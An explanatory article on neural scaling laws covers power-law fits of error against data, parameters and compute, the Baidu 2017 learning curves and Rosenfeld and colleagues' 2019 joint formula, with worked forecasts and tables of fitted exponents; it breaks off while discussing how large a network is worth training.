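# The neural scaling law: power-law relations between error, data and model size, and their use in predicting large models

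## What the scaling law says and how a forecast is made from it

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to the scale of its training: the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computing power. In the usual form, error falls as a power of scale, steeply at first and then more slowly, and levels off at a floor. The formula has three unknown constants, which researchers can estimate from a handful of small training runs. They can then use the formula to estimate the error of a large run before anyone pays for it. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes scaling laws as planning tools. He also warns that these "laws" are regularities within one controlled family of experiments and are nothing like laws of physics.

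### The quantities

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on many examples with the correct outputs and makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the difference. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. D is the amount of training data, measured here in tokens.

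A large network can memorise its training examples, so its error on them can understate its error on new data. Researchers therefore measure error on data held out from training. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, tested all the models in a comparison on a single validation set that shared no examples with any training set. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing.

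The usual error measure for language models is cross-entropy loss. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. These losses are averaged over the held-out text and reported in nats per token. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 1.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% on the right token.

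Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a dense transformer (the standard language-model design, with every parameter at work on every token), Kaplan and colleagues estimated it by counting. Running the model forward on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens

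C ≈ 6ND.

A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but this is a small share of the total when the network's layers are wide relative to that length.

Researchers count N in different ways. Kaplan and colleagues left out the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, but other teams include it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of the field, examined 51 papers and found that only 36 defined the variables in their equations. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable law from each, so the choice need not determine whether a law appears.

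### The formula and its constants

Let X stand for whichever of N, D or C the experimenter varies. The law is

error = a X^(-b) + floor.

When X is compute, C, the error at each value of C is normally the lowest achievable with any split of that compute between parameters and data.

The floor is the error that remains however large X becomes. The excess error is the error above the floor, and only this part follows the power law. The exponent b determines how fast the excess falls. Multiplying X by 10 divides the excess by 10^b, whatever the starting value of X. The constant a is the excess error at X = 1. Nobody trains models at that scale, so a means little by itself, and its value depends on the units of X.

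The loss should have a floor because even a perfect model would be unsure of the next word in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpreted the floor as an estimate of the data's entropy, the uncertainty left to a perfect predictor. On that interpretation, the excess loss is the model's distance from the true distribution (its Kullback–Leibler divergence). They had to assume that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the distribution exactly. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, their fits gave a floor of 3.12 nats per token when they varied N and 3.13 when they varied C, which is consistent with the entropy interpretation. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language.

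The floor also cannot be read as the entropy when another resource stays fixed. If X is data and the model size is fixed, the curve levels off where the model runs out of capacity, so the floor includes that model's shortcomings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) allows for this by fitting a separate floor and a separate exponent at each fixed value of N or D.

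They also compared the power law with an exponential curve, in which the excess shrinks by the same factor each time a fixed amount is added to X, rather than each time X is multiplied by a fixed amount. For two-layer transformers trained on web text, the best exponential's mean squared error was about 11 times the power law's when N varied, and about 53 times when D varied.

### A forecast from three small runs

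Suppose a family of models follows the law with a = 10, b = 0.3 and a floor of 1.5, and an experimenter who knows none of these numbers trains models at X = 10^3, 10^4 and 10^5. The losses come out at 2.759, 2.131 and 1.816. (The example is invented, and free of the noise that real runs have.)

Start with the drops from one run to the next. The floor is in both losses, so it cancels:

2.759 − 2.131 = 0.628

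2.131 − 1.816 = 0.315

Each tenfold increase in X divides the excess by 10^b, so each drop is smaller than the last by the same factor. The ratio of the drops is 0.628 / 0.315 = 1.994, so b = log₁₀(1.994) = 0.300.

If the third run's excess over the floor is e, the second run's is 1.994e. The loss fell by 0.315 between the two runs, so 0.994e = 0.315 and e = 0.317. Subtracting this from the third run's loss gives a floor of 1.816 − 0.317 = 1.499, which would be 1.5 without rounding.

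Going from 10^5 to 10^7 takes two more tenfold steps, each of which divides the excess by 1.994. The excess falls from 0.317 to 0.080, and adding back the floor gives a forecast of 1.579, which matches the true curve. The experimenter has predicted the result of a run a hundred times larger than any on hand without needing a, though it can now be calculated from any of the three points.

This kind of subtraction also helps with real data. *Skaling* (2026), which studies how to fit loss as a joint function of model size and data, takes differences between pairs of runs in which one run has at least as large a model and as much data as the other, and a lower loss. It fits the shape of the curve to those differences alone, then recovers the floor. This reduced most of the standard formula's extrapolation errors on both of its datasets, which suggests that a poorly determined floor had caused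 much of the error.

A weakness of this method is that it infers the floor rather than observing it. In the arithmetic above, given the third loss and the last drop, the floor depended only on the ratio 1.994, that is, on b. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues more generally that the floor and the parameter for the curve's shape amount to one degree of freedom, so a fitted floor does not measure the true irreducible error. In the invented example, the fitted and true floors are equal because the losses obey the formula exactly. With real losses, the fitted floor is best treated as a constant that helps the curve predict, and any claim about the entropy of language based on it needs further support.

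### Log-log axes and the missing floor

Scaling laws usually appear on log-log axes, where each equal step along either axis stands for multiplication by a fixed factor. Moving the floor to the left-hand side of the law and taking logarithms gives

log(error − floor) = log a − b log X,

the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Without the subtraction there is no such simplification, because the logarithm of a sum does not split up. The example shows the difference:

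| X | Loss | Log of loss | Excess (loss − 1.5) | Log of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2.759 | 0.441 | 1.259 | 0.1 |
| 10^4 | 2.131 | 0.329 | 0.631 | −0.2 |
| 10^5 | 1.816 | 0.259 | 0.316 | −0.5 |
| 10^6 | 1.658 | 0.220 | 0.158 | −0.8 |
| 10^7 | 1.579 | 0.199 | 0.079 | −1.1 |

The last column falls by exactly 0.3 at every step. The log of the raw loss falls by 0.112, 0.070, 0.039 and then 0.021, so its curve flattens.

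Over a short range, that curve can easily be mistaken for a straight line, which can lead to large forecasting errors. A straight line through the second and third runs on log-log axes, with no floor, has a slope of −0.069 and forecasts a loss of 1.32 at X = 10^7. No model in this family can reach that loss at any scale, because the floor is 1.5. The fitted exponent is also less than a quarter of its true value.

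Real fits show the same distortion. Barkeshli and colleagues took six models from Pythia, a public series of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens, and fitted loss against N with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero, but they fitted their 2020 laws without a floor, so their exponents are not directly comparable with those from later fits that include one.

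Assuming the wrong floor also distorts the forecast, though less severely. If the experimenter had assumed a floor of 1.4 and drawn the line for the excess through the last two runs, b would have been 0.24 and the forecast 1.535. With a floor of 1.6, they would have been 0.39 and 1.636. Here the experimenter could detect the error by checking the first run, because the three points no longer line up when the floor is wrong. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that learn from images and text, also reports that lowering the assumed floor lowered every fitted exponent. Some comparisons between exponents still held. Even with the floor cut to a twentieth of its fitted value, the exponent for one type of image-and-text model was 0.144, still about twice the 0.073 for text.

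### What a small exponent costs

The excess error is proportional to X^(-b), so halving it requires X to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b). With b = 0.3 the factor is 10.1, which matches the table, where the excess falls from 0.316 at X = 10^5 to 0.158 at X = 10^6. The factor is 4 for b = 0.5, about a thousand for b = 0.1, and about a million for b = 0.05.

That last figure is plausible. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for loss against compute. *The Scaling Paradox*, a Forethought essay on diminishing returns to scale, reports from OpenAI's graph of the 2020 results that lowering the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. That law has no floor, so the whole loss halves. When a law has a floor, only the part of the loss above the floor halves, and in the invented example no amount of scale would halve a loss of 1.816.

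A small exponent means that even a slight reduction in loss takes a large increase in model size or data, but that reduction may still be useful. The scaling law does not measure how useful it is. Henighan and colleagues adapted their image models to classify pictures and found that classification kept improving with model size even where the original loss had almost stopped falling.

### What the forecast assumes

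The three-run arithmetic gives an answer for any three losses that fall by shrinking amounts. Whether that answer is meaningful depends on how the experimenter produced the losses and whether the large run continues the same series.

All the runs have to draw on the same data source. Hestness and colleagues shuffled each training set before cutting it into pieces of increasing size, so that the small pieces would resemble the whole. Without shuffling, a curve against D could partly reflect a drift from one kind of text to another. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the floor and the slope, in which case constants from the small runs no longer apply. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also has to stay the same, because loss per token depends on how much text a token holds.

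The experimenter should also use the same recipe each time the model is enlarged. Kaplan and colleagues found that, at a fixed N, varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. The balance between model size and data matters much more. They found that returns diminish if either N or D stays fixed while the other grows. If the small runs all had 20 tokens per parameter and the large one has five, its loss will probably be higher than forecast.

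Training settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) have to be equally well tuned at every scale. Barkeshli and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of the loss at a given N and D, which is the lowest loss over all settings tried. The requirement is hard to meet because small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones. Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 settings per scale, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

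If poor tuning leaves the smallest run in the invented example 0.1 too high, at 2.859, and the other two are fine, the ratio of the drops becomes 2.31. Then b rises to 0.36 and the floor to 1.58, and the forecast for X = 10^7 goes from 1.579 to 1.621. The forecast is too pessimistic even though the fitted curve is too steep, because the overestimated floor raises the forecast more than the overestimated slope lowers it.

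Finally, the small runs and the large one must all lie in the same regime. Hestness and colleagues divide the learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing. With more data, error follows the power law, and eventually it levels off at the floor. Runs from the first region do not belong in the fit. The trend can also break beyond the largest small run, where there are no measurements. Zhao mentions that a trend can hold over several orders of magnitude and then break because high-quality text runs out or the length of text a model reads at once changes.

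The common safeguard is to leave some larger runs out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts them. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* did this twice. It first fitted runs of up to 8 × 10^19 operations to predict results at 4 × 10^20, which is 5 times as many, and then fitted runs up to that level to predict results at 10^21, which is 2.5 times as many again. The forecast in the example extrapolates to a hundred times its largest run, and Zhao and Ren point out that any error in the exponent matters more with every further factor of ten.

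## Baidu's 2017 learning curves for translation, text, images and speech

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training data, and researchers were extrapolating such curves decades before language models became large. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues proposed extrapolating them to decide which classifiers were worth training on a full database, since training every candidate took too long. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, where they worked, a single network for recognising handwritten digits took three weeks to train on the full set of 60,000 images.

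Their method also used the error on the training examples themselves, which rises with D because a larger set is harder to memorise. They assumed that the two errors approach the same floor at the same rate from opposite sides:

test error = floor + a D^(-b)

training error = floor − a D^(-b).

The sum of the two errors is then twice the floor, and their difference is 2a D^(-b), which plots as a straight line on log-log axes. If the symmetry holds, the experimenter can calculate the floor from each pair of measurements instead of inferring it from the bend in one curve, as in the three-run forecast. Cortes and colleagues measured a new digit network at three training sizes and forecast that, with all 60,000 images, its error would be less than half that of LeNet, the established network. When they trained it on the full set, the result agreed well with the forecast.

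The exponents in these experiments lay between 0.5 and 1 and were smaller for harder tasks. Theorists had expected similar values. In *Four Types of Learning Curves* (1992), Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto derived the exponent b from the type of problem. If the training labels contain no mistakes, b is 1 when only one setting of the parameters is correct and 2 when a range of settings is. With noisy labels, b is 0.5 for a machine that always gives the same answer to the same input. For a machine that answers partly at random, the error falls towards a floor with b = 1. In *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), Amari proved that an entropy measure of the error approaches N/D for two-class problems with noiseless labels, whatever the network's architecture. Under any of these results, four times as much data is enough to halve the excess error.

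Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, measured learning curves on much more data, though with simpler learners. They trained four programs to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", on up to a billion words of text, when the usual training set had a million or fewer. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of words, and no program was near a plateau at the usual size. That trend cannot continue past 100% accuracy, and Hestness and colleagues later interpreted the same results as error falling as a power law with data size.

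### How the Baidu team built its curves

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu Research looked for power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They used network designs that had recently set records in each field. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

For each model design, the Baidu researchers first reproduced the published result on the full training set. They then shuffled the data and cut it into shards, each about twice the size of the last (0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), spanning two to three orders of magnitude. In most cases they also removed regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training examples, so that a network's capacity would depend on its size.

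On the smallest shard of the training data, the Baidu team tried different numbers of layers and layer widths to find the network with the lowest validation error. For the next shard, they enlarged that network in proportion to the data, or by somewhat less, and trained a new set of candidates around that size. They usually varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update) as well. They repeated this up to the largest shard and scored every network on the same validation set. Each point on the resulting curve may therefore come from a network of a different size.

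The team used the power law to guide part of this search. When the losses of the word models drifted above the line at 10% of their dataset, and those of the character models at 2%, the team suspected poor settings and searched harder. For large models, bigger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Trained networks did achieve these lower losses, but searching harder only where points lie above the line tends to straighten the curve. The smooth fits are therefore weaker evidence for a power law than they would be with equal tuning at every size.

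### Why one curve needed a constant

For German-to-English translation, the team measured learning curves for fixed-size networks as well as the composite curve, using 4.5 million sentence pairs. The networks were LSTMs, which process a sentence one token at a time and keep a memory of earlier tokens, and the error was the share of output tokens they got wrong. The exponent was 0.36 for a network with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. Both fits included an added constant and matched the measurements to within 0.6%.

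The fixed-size networks needed the constant because each one's curve levels off where its capacity runs out. In the composite curve, a larger shard can have a larger network, so no single network's limit flattens it. The errors were also still too far above the lowest error the data allow to level off, so a plain power law was adequate over a longer range.

The composite curve had an exponent of only about 0.128. Hestness and colleagues projected this figure by extending the trend forward, and the measured errors drifted away from the power law at the largest shards.

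The exponents 0.30 and 0.128 measure different things, so the drop between them does not show that letting the network grow slowed its learning. The fixed-size exponents describe only the excess error above a floor, while 0.128 describes the whole error. For any curve with a floor, the steepness of the whole error on log-log axes equals the exponent b times the fraction of the error that is excess. With b = 0.30, the steepness is 0.128 when the excess makes up 43% of the error. Since the composite fits have no floor, their exponents may understate how fast the excess was falling.

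### The exponents and the cost of halving the error

The table gives the composite exponents, with the factor by which the data would have to grow to halve the error, calculated as 2^(1/b).

| Task | Error measure | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Tokens wrong | 0.128 (projected) | about 225 times |
| Text, by word | Cross-entropy | 0.0656 | about 39,000 times |
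| Text, by character | Cross-entropy | 0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
| Images | First choice wrong (top-1) | 0.309 | 9.4 times |
| Images | Right class not in first five (top-5) | 0.488 | 4.1 times |
| Images | Cross-entropy | 0.350 | 7.2 times |
| Speech | Characters wrong | 0.299 | about 10 times |

Only the top-5 exponent for images is close to the 0.5 predicted by older theory. Hestness and colleagues could not explain the smaller exponents and suggested that they depend on the problem or the data. Their own proof, for a program that estimates a coin's probability of landing heads by counting heads, also gave 0.5.

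Doubling the data lowers the word models' loss by 4.4% and the top-1 error on images by 19%. The gap is just as large using cross-entropy for both, so it does not come from comparing different measures.

The estimate of how much more data it takes to halve the error is better supported for the image models than for the word models. The image models were ResNets, deep networks with connections that skip layers, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their error followed a power law from about 25 images per class up to 800, the largest training subset. The fitted curve falls by almost two thirds over that range, so the team observed a halving of the error. The word models were trained on 0.1% to 40% of a dataset of about a billion words, and the fitted loss falls by only a third over that 400-fold increase. Halving the loss from its value at the largest subset would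 take about 15 trillion words if the trend continued. It may well not continue, because the fit leaves out the minimum loss that the uncertainty of language imposes.

### Three regions, two of them observed

Hestness and colleagues saw two of their three regions in real tasks. The power-law region appeared in every task, and the region near guessing was clear in ImageNet. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks' cross-entropy was no better than 6.9 nats, the loss from giving all 1,000 classes equal probability.

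None of the real tasks reached the error floor. The team confirmed the floor only on toy problems, and argued that real tasks also have one because some inputs do not determine the right answer and some labels are wrong.

A single network's error can also plateau before it reaches the floor. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the composite trend up to larger amounts of data. Hestness and colleagues proposed human performance as a rough check. If people given the same information make fewer errors than the model, the model has probably not reached the floor.

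Speech networks with 3.5 times as many parameters did not plateau until they had five times as much audio. In text and images, where the team tried more model sizes, the best number of parameters grew as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 1. The exponent was about 0.69 for two-layer LSTMs on words and 0.57 for ResNets on images, so with ten times as much data, the best models had 4.9 and 3.7 times as many parameters, respectively. The best size grew faster for character models, with an exponent of 0.78 or 0.92 depending on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

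"Best" means the lowest validation error on a given shard, without regularisation and with no fixed limit on compute. Networks too large for their shard overfitted. These exponents therefore do not give the compute-optimal split between parameters and data.

### Does a better architecture change the exponent?

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture multiplies the error by a constant factor at every data size, which changes a in the formula but not the slope, b. They wrote in the body of the paper that improvements "might not" raise the exponent, but in the conclusion that they do not.

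Direct evidence on how architecture affects the exponent came from two of the four fields, text and speech. For word-level language models, the team compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks, which put each word through several steps of processing. The four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones at every size, and all three curves had nearly the same slope. For speech, the team compared Baidu's Deep Speech 2 with a network that had a very different encoder and decoder, and found exponents within 0.7% of 0.299. The character-level experiments varied the optimizer, not the architecture. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam lowered the curve by about 5% and moved the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. The translation and image experiments each used one family of networks. All the architectures compared were recurrent, meaning they process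 a sequence step by step, so the experiments covered a small part of the range of possible designs.

Exponents that are "nearly the same" can still imply very different data requirements. Hestness and colleagues report 0.0656, give or take 1%, for all the word models, but their summary table lists 0.066 for the LSTMs and 0.070 for the highway networks. Over a 400-fold range of data, that gap changes the ratio of the losses by less than 3%, but halving the loss takes 36,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.066 and 20,000 times as much with 0.070.

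A larger test came from Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, a study of neural machine translation. They trained three kinds of translation model, each with about 300 million parameters, on up to 512 million sentence pairs: a standard transformer with an encoder and a decoder, a hybrid with an LSTM as its decoder, and a transformer with a decoder only. They fitted

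loss = a (1/D + c)^b,

where c stands for the limited capacity of the model. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three, with a and c differing between them. The model sizes were fixed, so the Baidu figures to set beside this are 0.30 and 0.36, not 0.128.

When two architectures share an exponent, the worse one can match the better one by training on more data by a constant factor. This factor is the ratio of their values of a, raised to the power 1/b. Based on Bansal and colleagues' constants, the hybrid needs about 8% more data than the standard transformer, as long as data and not capacity is the limit. The researchers did not know whether this would hold for very different classes of architecture.

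Hestness and colleagues suspected that changing the exponent would require changing the data, and later work partly supports this. Bansal and colleagues found that filtering noisy web text did not change their exponent, but training on back-translated text, in which another model produces the source sentences from the target ones, lowered it from 0.27 to about 0.2. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also reports that switching the input dataset or adding noise to it strongly affects the exponent.

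Larger changes of architecture provide evidence against the claim. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A constant shift would have kept that factor the same. Switching optimizers did produce a constant shift, as it had at Baidu. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues raised the exponent by adding depth to transformers during training. A small change to the connections between layers also raised it, by less, but that gain vanished when they reused settings tuned for the standard design. Two designs can therefore show the same exponent because only one was tuned properly.

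Both results relate error to compute, so neither repeats the Baidu test, which varied the amount of data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, still defend a version of the original claim. They argue that current language models share fixed exponents and that design details affect only the coefficients. The evidence supports the Baidu conclusion fairly well for variants of one design, but not as a rule for all architectures.

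### Choosing an architecture on small data

If two learning curves have the same slope and no floor, the ratio of their errors is constant, so the architecture that does better on a small subset of the training data also does better on a large one. Hestness and colleagues inferred that researchers, or automatic search programs, could try out designs on small datasets and scale up only the most promising.

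They did not carry out such a search. They also required that the small dataset already be in the power-law region, which is hard to check. Some badly tuned or badly initialised networks did no better than guessing even with enough data to improve, and the team left how to decide what counts as enough to future work.

The inference is also sensitive to small differences in slope. Suppose one network's error is 10% higher than another's on the small shard, but its exponent is 0.35 and the other's is 0.30. The two errors become equal once the data have grown about sevenfold, and beyond that point the network that did worse on the small shard has the lower error.

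Cortes and colleagues warned in 1993 that the ranking of classifiers can change with more data, using a hypothetical case in which the best of three at 10,000 examples falls behind beyond 15,000. Banko and Brill reported a real case in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion to their 2001 paper. A program that relied on counts of the words on either side of a gap in the text was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. They tuned none of their programs, and this one was little more than a lookup table, so the result is weak evidence about how two similar neural networks would compare. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant. It compared ten architectures, including several kinds of transformer and networks based on convolutions, and found that the best one could change with scale.

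Small experiments can still help to choose between designs if they measure slopes as well as errors. Cortes and colleagues trained each candidate at several dataset sizes, fitted its curve and compared the forecasts for the full dataset. Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, object that a single fitted curve doesn't show how wrong it might be. For classifiers of medical images, they instead forecast a range of plausible accuracies at up to 50 times the original amount of data. If the ranges for two candidates overlap heavily at the full size, the small runs have not established which is better.

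## Rosenfeld and colleagues' 2019 formula for data and model size together

Baidu's composite curves give the error for an amount of data only after someone has searched for the best network for that amount. An engineer planning a large run has to choose both the amount of data and the number of parameters, and would like to know the error for any pair before training. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, asked whether one function could predict it. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2020. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, say that to their knowledge it gave the first scaling formula with more than one input.

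### One rule for every network size

The experiments covered six image datasets and three text datasets. For each one, the team took a standard network, varied its number of parameters by factors of four, and trained every size on the full dataset, half of it, a quarter, and so on down to 1/32 or 1/64. This gave 42 to 49 combinations per dataset. On ImageNet, the networks ranged from ResNet-50, with 25.5 million parameters, to a version 4,096 times smaller, and the training sets ranged from 1.2 million images to about 19,000. Image subsets kept the same class proportions as the full dataset, text subsets were random sentences, and the test sets never changed.

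Rosenfeld and colleagues call the procedure for resizing a network a scaling policy. Their main policy changed only the width. For an image network, this meant multiplying the number of channels in every convolutional layer by the same factor, so the small network and the factor determine the large network exactly. They kept the learning rate, the batch size and the other training settings the same at every size, which avoided the compute-intensive search at full scale that Baidu had needed for its curves.

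### From two saturating curves to one formula

The derivation starts from the observed effect of increasing either network size N or dataset size D while holding the other fixed. The error falls roughly as a power of the quantity being increased, until it levels off at a value that depends on the fixed one.

Now let N become very large. By the first observation, the error settles at the level set by D. The second observation applies to networks of every size, including very large ones, so this level must itself fall as a power of D towards some constant. The same argument works with the roles exchanged: for a very large D, the remaining error must fall as a power of N towards a constant. If both N and D are very large, the two constants have to be equal. The simplest function that satisfies all this is

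error = a_D D^(-b_D) + a_N N^(-b_N) + floor.

Data and model size each have their own coefficient and exponent, and the error floor doesn't depend on either resource. When N is very large, the middle term approaches zero and leaves an ordinary learning curve against D, just as the first term approaches zero when D is very large.

By this argument alone, a_D and b_D could also change with N, and a_N and b_N with D. Rosenfeld and colleagues treated all four as constants for simplicity. They claimed only that this approximated their measurements well, not that it was the true law.

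### The envelope that starts at guessing

The sum fails for very small networks and datasets, because it grows without limit as N or D approaches zero. A program that guesses among the 1,000 ImageNet classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, and a poorly trained network should do about as badly, but no worse. The team therefore wrapped the sum in a second function, which they called an envelope. If s is the sum above and g is the error from guessing, the full formula is

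error = g × s / √(s² + h²),

where h is a constant that sets where the transition happens. (The paper writes the same expression with a complex number.) When s is much larger than h, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to g. When s is much smaller than h, the error is close to g × s / h, which is proportional to the sum, so the power laws reappear.

Multiplying s and h by the same number leaves the error unchanged, so the team could set a_D to 1. For images, g follows from the number of classes, which leaves five constants to fit. For text, the team also estimated g, for a total of six constants.

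Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the envelope as "solely a convenience". Their measurements had suggested the sum but not this particular transition, and other functions that behave the same way at both ends might work as well. The envelope also assumes that a tiny network with plenty of data and a large network with hardly any data start from the same error. That is reasonable when all classes are equally common, but less so for text, where some words are far more frequent than others. This causes some misfit on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

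### How well the formula fits

To test the fit, the team repeatedly left out a tenth of the runs, estimated the constants from the rest and compared the predicted errors with the measured ones. On every dataset, the relative differences averaged below 1%, with a standard deviation below 5%. The fit was about as good when they varied depth instead of width on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the formula also fit the results for three architectures and two optimizers.

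In his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) concludes from the depth experiments that error depends on width and depth separately, rather than on the number of parameters as such. N in the formula is therefore the size of a network built according to one scaling policy, and constants fitted to wider networks may not apply to deeper ones.

The table gives the fitted exponents, with the floors that the constants imply.

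| Dataset | Full training set | Largest network (parameters) | b_D | b_N | Implied floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million images | 25.5 million | 0.75 | 0.61 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 images | 45 million | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 images | 11 million | 0.70 | 0.51 | 10% |
| DTD (textures) | 5,640 images | 11 million | 0.40 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Aircraft | 10,000 images | 11 million | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0 |
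| UCF101 (actions) | 13,000 images | 11 million | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million words | 20 million | 0.81 | 0.34 | 3.80 nats |
| WikiText-2 | 2 million words | 20 million | 1.01 | 0.22 | 3.86 nats |
| WikiText-103 | 100 million words | 41 million | 0.74 | 0.56 | 3.20 nats |

The fitted floors are not credible estimates of each dataset's irreducible error. Four of them are zero, although the derivation assumes that every dataset has some irreducible error. For the textures, the formula still gives an error of about 75% with all the data, so those runs give almost no information about where the error will level off. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share a test text, but the fitted floor for WikiText-2 is 0.66 nats higher. Its smaller vocabulary should make the text easier to predict, so at least one of the two floors is wrong.

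Some exponents also mean little, such as the 1.16 for model size in the texture networks. Those networks hardly benefited from extra parameters, and the network term stays below 3% of the data term.

The ImageNet exponent of 0.75 for data does not conflict with Baidu's 0.309 for the same error measure, because Baidu's number describes the whole error, while b_D describes one term of the sum, before the floor and the envelope. The fitted constants give sensible errors if D and N are fractions of the full dataset and of ResNet-50. On that reading, a very large network would have an error of 76% with 25 images per class and 26% with 800, the range over which Baidu saw a power law. The average slope between those points on log-log axes is 0.31. The close match with Baidu's exponent may be partly luck, since the two teams trained their networks differently.

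The team did not compare this formula with any others, so its good fit does not show that it is better than the alternatives. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, makes the same criticism of research on deep networks in general. It argues that, without statistical tests or comparisons with other curves, the power law is only a good candidate.

### Predicting the larger runs

Leaving out random runs mostly tests whether the formula can interpolate between the remaining ones. For a harder test, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the constants only on small networks with small datasets, then predicted the runs with both larger networks and larger datasets. On ImageNet, they fitted five constants to 20 runs, which used networks up to 1/16 of full size and up to 1/8 of the data, and predicted six larger runs. The largest of those six used about 128 times as much compute as the largest run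 in the fit.

The predictions for ImageNet were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In the same test on WikiText-103, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

These averages keep the sign of each miss, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. On ImageNet, the formula overestimated the error by 4.5% on average. Combining this average with the standard deviation gives a typical miss of about 6.5%. For ResNet-50 on the full dataset, where the formula gives an error of roughly 28%, that is 1.8 percentage points. This is accurate enough to plan a training run, but not to choose between two designs whose errors differ by one percentage point.

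The typical miss for WikiText-103, calculated in the same way, is about 1.8% of the loss. This percentage makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce. For the full-size run, 1.8% of the loss is about 0.06 nats, and the fitted excess over the floor is only 0.34 nats. If the fitted floor is roughly right, a miss of that size is nearly a fifth of the loss that scaling can change.

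The method fails when the small runs do little better than guessing. With the ImageNet constants, the smallest network trained on the smallest subset has an error of 99.1%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. Such runs constrain the exponents very little, because even large changes in s barely change the error. This is why extrapolations from the smallest runs were poor for the aircraft, textures and actions datasets. At 1/32 of the data, the network trains on only about three pictures of each type of aircraft. Extrapolation also became unstable when there were few more runs than constants to fit.

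Rosenfeld and colleagues chose the shape of their formula after looking at complete sets of measurements, which included the largest networks. They left the large runs out only when estimating the constants. The test shows that small runs can determine the constants once the right shape is known. It is weaker evidence that someone who had seen only the small runs would have chosen that shape.

### How large a network is worth training?

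With a fixed dataset, each enlargement of the network brings a smaller gain, because the data term stays where it is. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest stopping when the data term is some chosen multiple, T, of the network term. With a_D set to 1, the largest useful network is

N_max = (a_N T)^(1/b_N) × D^(b_D/b_N).

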